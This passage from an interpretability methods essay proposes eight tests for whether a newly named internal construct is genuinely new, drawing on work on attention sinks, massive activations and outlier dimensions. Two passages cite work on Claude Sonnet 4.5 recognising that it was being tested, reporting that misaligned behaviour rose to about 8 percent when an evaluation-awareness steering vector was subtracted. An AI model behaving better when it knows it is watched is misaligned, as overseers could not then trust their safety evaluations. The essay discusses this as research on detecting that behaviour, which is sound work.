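The sink collapsed in Llama but survived in GPT-2 and Pythia. Its survival there was not due to a weak intervention, because the intervention badly damaged prediction in all three models, while clamping random dimensions did little. The test used only eight text sequences, but the contrast is large. A result about the two phenomena in one family of models therefore need not hold in another.

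### Which causes which?

Chen and colleagues argue that sinks cause massive activations during training. The gradient, the signal used to correct the network, travels backwards along the same routes that attention used going forwards, so a token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients from all of them. In several models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The normalization step divides the gradient by roughly the size of the activation, so a huge activation limits the gradient.

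To test this, they changed only the backward calculation in one part of attention, shrinking the gradients at sink tokens. The trained model kept substantial sinks, but its massive activations were much smaller. Since nothing else in training had changed, this is convincing evidence that gradients help create massive activations.

The long-context result from Sun and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this account, because the spikes grew as the sinks disappeared. The conflict may come from how the sinks were measured. The pressure that Chen and colleagues describe depends on the total attention that later tokens give to the first one, and counting heads above a threshold only roughly captures that total. Measuring the total in the long-context models would help resolve the conflict.

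If both accounts are right, attention sinks promote massive activations during training, and in models like Llama the massive activations then maintain the sinks. Sinks and massive activations are related but distinct, so they should have separate names, even though most current models have both.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier formed again inside it. The paper takes this as a sign that massive activations serve a function. But other methods have removed them without raising perplexity, which suggests that the function depends on the model's design.

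### Massive activations and the activation norm

Massive activations should also be compared with the activation norm, one of the simplest baselines. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, made this comparison in a 51-million-parameter model. When they enlarged the model's largest channel (one dimension of the residual stream) during training, it shrank back towards its former size. A small random channel did so much less, which suggested that the model regulated its massive activation in particular.

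A random channel is a poor control because it is much smaller than the largest channel. McClendon and colleagues therefore compared enlarging the largest channel alone with enlarging the top 16, increasing the token's overall size (its norm) equally in both cases. The model removed 73 percent of the excess in one case and 71 percent in the other. Removing the largest channel changed the norm by only about 5 percent, and the gradient followed the norm. For this purpose, "massive activation" was a new name for part of the norm.

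That conclusion may not carry over to fully trained models. In the small model, the largest channel was the top of a continuum. In Pythia-410m, the largest ratio between successive channels grew from about 1 to about 17 during training. This left a few channels far above the rest, with no comparable channels to use as a matched control.

McClendon and colleagues identify those channels as numbers 357, 130 and 966, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* found the same three, so the measurement is evidently reproducible. But retraining the model from two other random seeds gave entirely different channels each time. "Massive activation" therefore describes a role that some channel fills in each of these models, whereas "channel 357" is a specific component of one trained model.

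### One name for two kinds of outlier

Researchers often use "outlier dimension" for the dimensions that hold massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found a different kind of outlier dimension in the last layer of eight models, where there were no massive activations by a standard criterion. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these outlier dimensions out of several thousand dimensions, and most of the outliers were not outliers in earlier layers.

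These dimensions also have a different function, which is to favor common words. Setting 36 of them to zero in Pythia-12b lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, and the model predicted a wider range of tokens. Zeroing 36 random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. When the researchers kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the". When they kept the same number of random dimensions instead, it predicted about 7,250.

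"Outlier dimension" therefore refers to at least two things, and the confusion has probably affected comparisons between papers. An earlier study of BERT found that removing outlier dimensions made the model predict common words more often, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues report. They note that the earlier study used a different kind of model and a different definition of an outlier.

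Even within the last layer, dimensions that meet the definition may not share a function. The most extreme outliers were in OPT-13b, where four dimensions averaged 29 standard deviations above the mean. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 42.7 to 42.5 percent, apparently because their effects on the output largely cancel out.

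## Which tests should a new construct pass before it counts as new?

Excluding the heads that scored high on both measures separated two kinds of attention head, while a control of equal size showed that one activation spike, a "massive activation", was part of the norm. Nobody has yet combined such tests into a standard for new constructs. Researchers have proposed standards for related problems, but a relabeled measure could meet most of them.

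### Published proposals

The proposal closest to psychology is Freiesleben's (2026) *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, which argues that researchers should write down a nomological network before they build a benchmark. For a reasoning benchmark, they might predict that, across models, reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores but correlate only weakly with emotional-intelligence scores. They then build tests for each narrow task, check the correlations, and revise either the tests or the network where the results don't match the predictions. Psychologists rarely do this on a large scale because every participant has to take every test, but running another benchmark on the same models is easy.

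Freiesleben's proposal concerns what models can do rather than their internals, but its first step still applies. A team that names a direction should say which measures the direction ought to track and which it ought not to. The proposal's approach to failed predictions applies less well. When results contradict the network, either the test or the theory may be at fault, and Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. A team that applied this reasoning to its own new direction could dismiss every failed prediction as bad measurement.

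Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, deal with internals directly. They set out five questions to ask about a supposed mechanism, and to ask again as evidence comes in:

- Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or some larger pattern the right thing to study?
- Does the model use the information found there?
- What does the component do with it?
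- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across conditions and training runs?

They add that measurement choices affect every answer, and use zebra finches to show how an intervention can mislead. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch's song, yet finches recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes from disturbing downstream circuits. But none of the five questions requires a comparison with an older measure. If the older measure tracks a real mechanism, the same measure under a new name will do well on all five.

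*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) comes closer to testing for novelty. Khadka trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections, and checked the results with a "validity battery" of three tests. The circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers found by hand, the behaviour should collapse without the circuit, and a random circuit of the same size should fail. On the task of choosing the right gendered pronoun, the circuit contained all seven known components, and the random circuit scored zero.

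The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. Khadka's circuit had 628 connections, which made it large enough to include the right parts by luck. An older search method, ACDC, produced a slightly less faithful circuit with only 67. The test also doesn't apply to a structure that nobody has found before.

In the most useful comparison in *MechRL*, which is outside the battery, Khadka compared each new circuit with an equal number of the connections that an older method ranked highest. The new circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours. Between 30 and 50 percent of their connections came from below the older ranking's cutoff, and deleting those usually made the circuit less faithful. If the circuits were only a relabeled version of the old ranking, they would have contained none from below the cutoff.

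Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) judges research by practical tasks and recommends trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested. No method, including sparse autoencoders, beat a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. According to the post, a paper offering a new method must compare it with baselines, while a paper offering understanding mainly needs to make correct, nontrivial predictions. The second standard is too lenient for a claim of novelty, because a relabeled measure makes the same correct predictions as the original.

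Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a practical task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail elsewhere.

### Eight tests in order

Each test below has a precedent, but none of the proposals above puts the tests in this order or includes the decision rule that follows.

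| | Test | What a pass rules out | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the nearest old measures, and the pass marks, in advance | Weak rivals and moving goalposts | Freiesleben's networks |
| 2 | Report agreement with the old measures, singly and combined, corrected for noise | One quantity that looks like two because the readings are noisy | Spearman, Campbell and Fiske |
| 3 | Report the gain on new data over all the old measures together | A measure that adds nothing to prediction | Sechrest, conditional probing |
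| 4 | Repeat the analysis on a randomized network | A property of the text or the method, not of training | The "dead salmon" test |
| 5 | Intervene, with matched controls | Information the model holds but doesn't use, and effects that any equal push would have | Khadka's battery |
| 6 | Intervene again with the old measures held fixed | An effect that depends on changing the old quantity | Clamping in the J-space study |
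| 7 | Look for a double dissociation | One shared resource that some tasks need more than others | Neurology |
| 8 | Have another team repeat the work on another model | A quirk of one model or one laboratory | Hu and colleagues' fifth question |

The tests go roughly from least to most effort. Running them in this order saves work, since there is little point in intervening on a score that changes whenever someone rewords the prompt.

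For test 1, the list should include at least one measure computed from the text alone, such as length or word counts; at least one computed from the output, such as entropy; the activation norm; and the existing probe, lens or direction closest in meaning to the new construct.

A claim that a structure is new should be tested against measures of known constructs, not against a linear probe trained to predict the outcome from the same activations. Given enough data, such a probe can reproduce anything that a score along one direction contributes, so no direction could improve on it. The probe is the right baseline for a claim that a method is useful.

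Fixing the pass marks early matters because researchers have many choices of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 1,320 circuit analyses to see how often reasonable changes in method changed the conclusion. The flip rate was 0.73, and standardising the metric, the most influential choice, lowered it by only 0.14. A team should therefore fix its whole analysis in advance, or report how the conclusion varies across reasonable versions of it.

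Test 2 needs reliable scores, and some popular scores are unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined scores for how well a written description of an SAE feature matches the feature's behaviour. When they drew a fresh sample of example texts and scored the same features again, reliability was between −0.08 and 0.35 across four scoring methods and two models. The average scores hardly changed, so the scores would have looked stable in a paper that reported only averages. When reliability is near zero, the correction for noise divides by a number close to zero and can give almost any result. Van der Ben and colleagues class reliability below 0.5 as poor, and 0.5 would be a sensible minimum for going on to the later tests.

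In test 3, the new measure should improve prediction more than a second reading of the old measure would, because even a duplicate improves prediction a little when the old measure is noisy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which formalised test 4, calls correcting such errors "a very low bar". Passing test 4 is weak evidence for a construct, but failing it is a serious problem because the measure may be detecting the words of the prompt rather than the construct.

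For test 5, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a good method for sets of features. It compares the labeled set with random sets that match it in number of features, distribution across layers, and eligibility for selection, so that only their relation to the concept differs. It also compares the labeled set with the most influential features, which is a harder comparison than any random set provides.

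Test 8 requires both another team and another model because changing either can change the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging study in which different groups analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results. The direction itself need not recur in another model, just as the extreme channels did not keep the same index numbers when researchers retrained Pythia. But the construct should relate to the old measures and to behaviour in the same way. Psychologists have a similar requirement called measurement invariance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, defines it as an instrument measuring the same construct in two samples.

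### From results to a verdict

A construct must pass tests 1, 4 and 5 to be considered. Tests 2, 3, 6 and 7 determine which verdict it gets, and test 8 determines how widely that verdict applies. "Agreement" in the next table means the highest corrected correlation with the old measures, taken singly or combined. It counts as above or below 0.9 only if its whole confidence interval is on that side.

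| Agreement | Gain beyond a second reading | Effect with old measures held fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | No | None | Relabeled measure |
| Above 0.9 | Yes | None | Better measure of a known thing |
| Below 0.9 | Yes | Remains, with a double dissociation | New structure |
| Any other pattern | | | Undecided |

The tests can leave the question undecided, but the pattern of results usually suggests what to do next. If agreement is low but the effect disappears when the team holds the old quantity fixed, the new structure may be a separate cause that acts through the old one, and the team should check whether changing the old quantity also changes the new one. If agreement is high but an effect remains, the two may be distinct structures that usually change together, and the team should look for prompts where one changes without the other.

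### An invented construct called "commitment"

Suppose a team studies a model on 4,000 maths problems and finds a direction in its activations. The score along this direction, measured just before the model starts writing, predicts how many of ten fresh attempts will end in the same answer. The team calls this "commitment".

Its list of old measures contains the problem's length and wording, the output entropy, the activation norm, and an existing probe for confidence that someone had trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The confidence probe turns out to be the closest. It correlates 0.69 with commitment, so the two scores share only 48 percent of their variance and look like different things. But when the team rewords the problems, the reliabilities are 0.84 for commitment and 0.60 for the confidence probe, which gives

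0.69 / √(0.84 × 0.60) = 0.97

with an interval from 0.94 to 1. Combining the probe with the other old measures doesn't raise this noticeably.

Together, the old measures explain 25 percent of the variance in the outcome on new problems. Adding a second reading from the confidence probe raises this to 29 percent, and adding commitment instead raises it to 33 percent. The team repeats the analysis on 100 randomized copies of the network, and no copy yields a gain above 1 percentage point.

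Steering along the commitment direction raises the share of attempts that agree from 60 to 78 percent. The best matched control, a direction for formality, raises it to 64 percent. With confidence clamped, steering along commitment raises it to 63 percent, no better than the formality control.

Finally, the team looks for problems on which the confidence and commitment scores differ sharply. They differ by more than two standard deviations on 45 problems, but a gap that large remains on only one after the problems are reworded, which is too few to show a dissociation. By the rule above, commitment is a better measure of confidence. Monitoring tools could use it in place of the old probe, but these tests give no evidence that the model has a separate property of being committed.

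The verdict would have been a new structure if three results had been different. With a reliability of 0.90 for the old probe, the corrected correlation would have been 0.79, too low for noise to explain. Steering with confidence clamped would still have reached 74 percent. Steering along commitment would have changed the consistency of the model's answers but not its stated confidence, and steering along confidence would have done the reverse.

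### Objections

Strict tests may lead researchers to abandon ideas that need time to develop. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly objected to choosing research by its expected impact, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and suggests exploring freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, before an objective check. According to the same post, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds such checks useful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful along the way.

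The field could not meet a very strict standard today, so a journal that required all eight tests would publish very little. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates four common families of methods, including probes and SAEs, on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three criteria.

A team needs to run these tests only if it claims to have found a new construct. For example, a team that claims to have discovered "commitment" needs to compare it with measures of confidence, but it could skip that comparison if it reported only "a direction that predicts consistent answers."

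A new construct can be tested too early, because first versions of a measure are often noisy. Suppose a real new construct is unrelated to every old measure and would explain 16 percent of the variance in some outcome if measured perfectly. A crude readout with a reliability of 0.25 would add only 0.16 × 0.25, or 4 percent. A small gain from an unreliable measure should therefore be treated as inconclusive. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to develop shared guidelines but worry about the opposite error, in which a study looks rigorous merely because it passed a checklist. They would keep the requirements minimal and open to revision.

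Another objection is that two structures can predict the same things but work differently. This is correct, and networks often contain several routes to the same behaviour, so the rule never calls a measure relabeled based on prediction alone. Even with interventions, "the same" means the same on the prompts and interventions that the team tried. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues point out that classification needs a much less exact identification of a model's internal variables than editing a piece of knowledge does. Treating two structures that nobody can separate as one may be safe in a detector but cause trouble for someone trying to edit only one of them.

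The list of possible baselines also has no end, as Campbell and Fiske accepted for psychological traits. Authors can reasonably stop after the four kinds of measure in test 1, provided they release their scores and activations. A critic then has to name a specific measure, and can run the comparison without repeating the whole study. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for small results like this, which rarely justify their own paper. Even a short list of baselines would improve on practice in the neighbouring field of text-based social measures. Of the 17 papers from that field in *The Proxy Presumption*, only one fully showed that its measure agreed with an independent one, and only one fully showed that its measure predicted an outside criterion.

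Nothing in statistics or in the structure of neural networks singles out 0.9 as the cutoff, but a cutoff is still useful if the team sets it before seeing the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a preset cutoff has failed in a specific way, so researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. Three of that project's most useful results came from such failures. Readers can also check whether a verdict holds at other cutoffs. Commitment agrees with confidence at 0.97, so cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.9 give the same verdict. If a verdict changes between 0.88 and 0.92, the evidence should be reported as borderline.

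The strongest objection is that a theory can be valuable because it unifies things, even if it predicts nothing new. Cronbach and Meehl accepted a construct that lets fewer laws cover the same observations. Lan and colleagues describe a case in interpretability where two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network, and a third brought them under one framework and showed that both were partly right. Anyone who required new predictions could have undervalued the third paper.

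Work that unifies existing measures deserves credit, but not for finding new structure. The molecular account of temperature greatly improved physicists' understanding of heat, but thermometers still measured the same quantity. A unifying account should be judged by how many separate names and laws it makes unnecessary, so one that leaves all the old names in use and adds another hasn't unified anything.

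### Which tests should every paper run?

Tests 1 to 3 are practical for any paper that names a construct, because they need only recorded activations, some reworded prompts and a regression. Reading 4,000 prompts in five wordings takes 20,000 runs of the model. In Khadka's comparison, ACDC used between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs to find a single circuit, so checking reliability takes no more runs than a large circuit search. *Explanation Multiplicity* likewise reports that measuring how much a conclusion depends on the analysis takes little work compared with finding the circuit.

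Test 4 takes little compute for probes, where 19 randomized copies are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. For an SAE, each copy means training another dictionary, so one or two copies may be all that is practical. Test 5 should be required for any paper that claims a model *uses* the structure the paper describes.

Papers that make causal claims should also state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on identification assumptions. A wider audit of 30 papers found none either, although its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Writing the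 assumptions down takes a few paragraphs, and only testing them requires an experiment.

Tests 6 to 8 take a lot of work and are best kept for strong claims: that two structures are distinct, that a model has something like a human faculty, or that a safety decision can rest on the new measure. The work on evaluation awareness is a good candidate. Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but the rate rose to about 8 percent after researchers subtracted the steering vector. Google DeepMind raises the possibility, though it doubts it, that the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself could have produced the bad behaviour. The researchers could check this with test 6 by estimating a direction for misalignment from separate prompts, holding it fixed while subtracting the vector, and seeing how much of the 8 percent remained.
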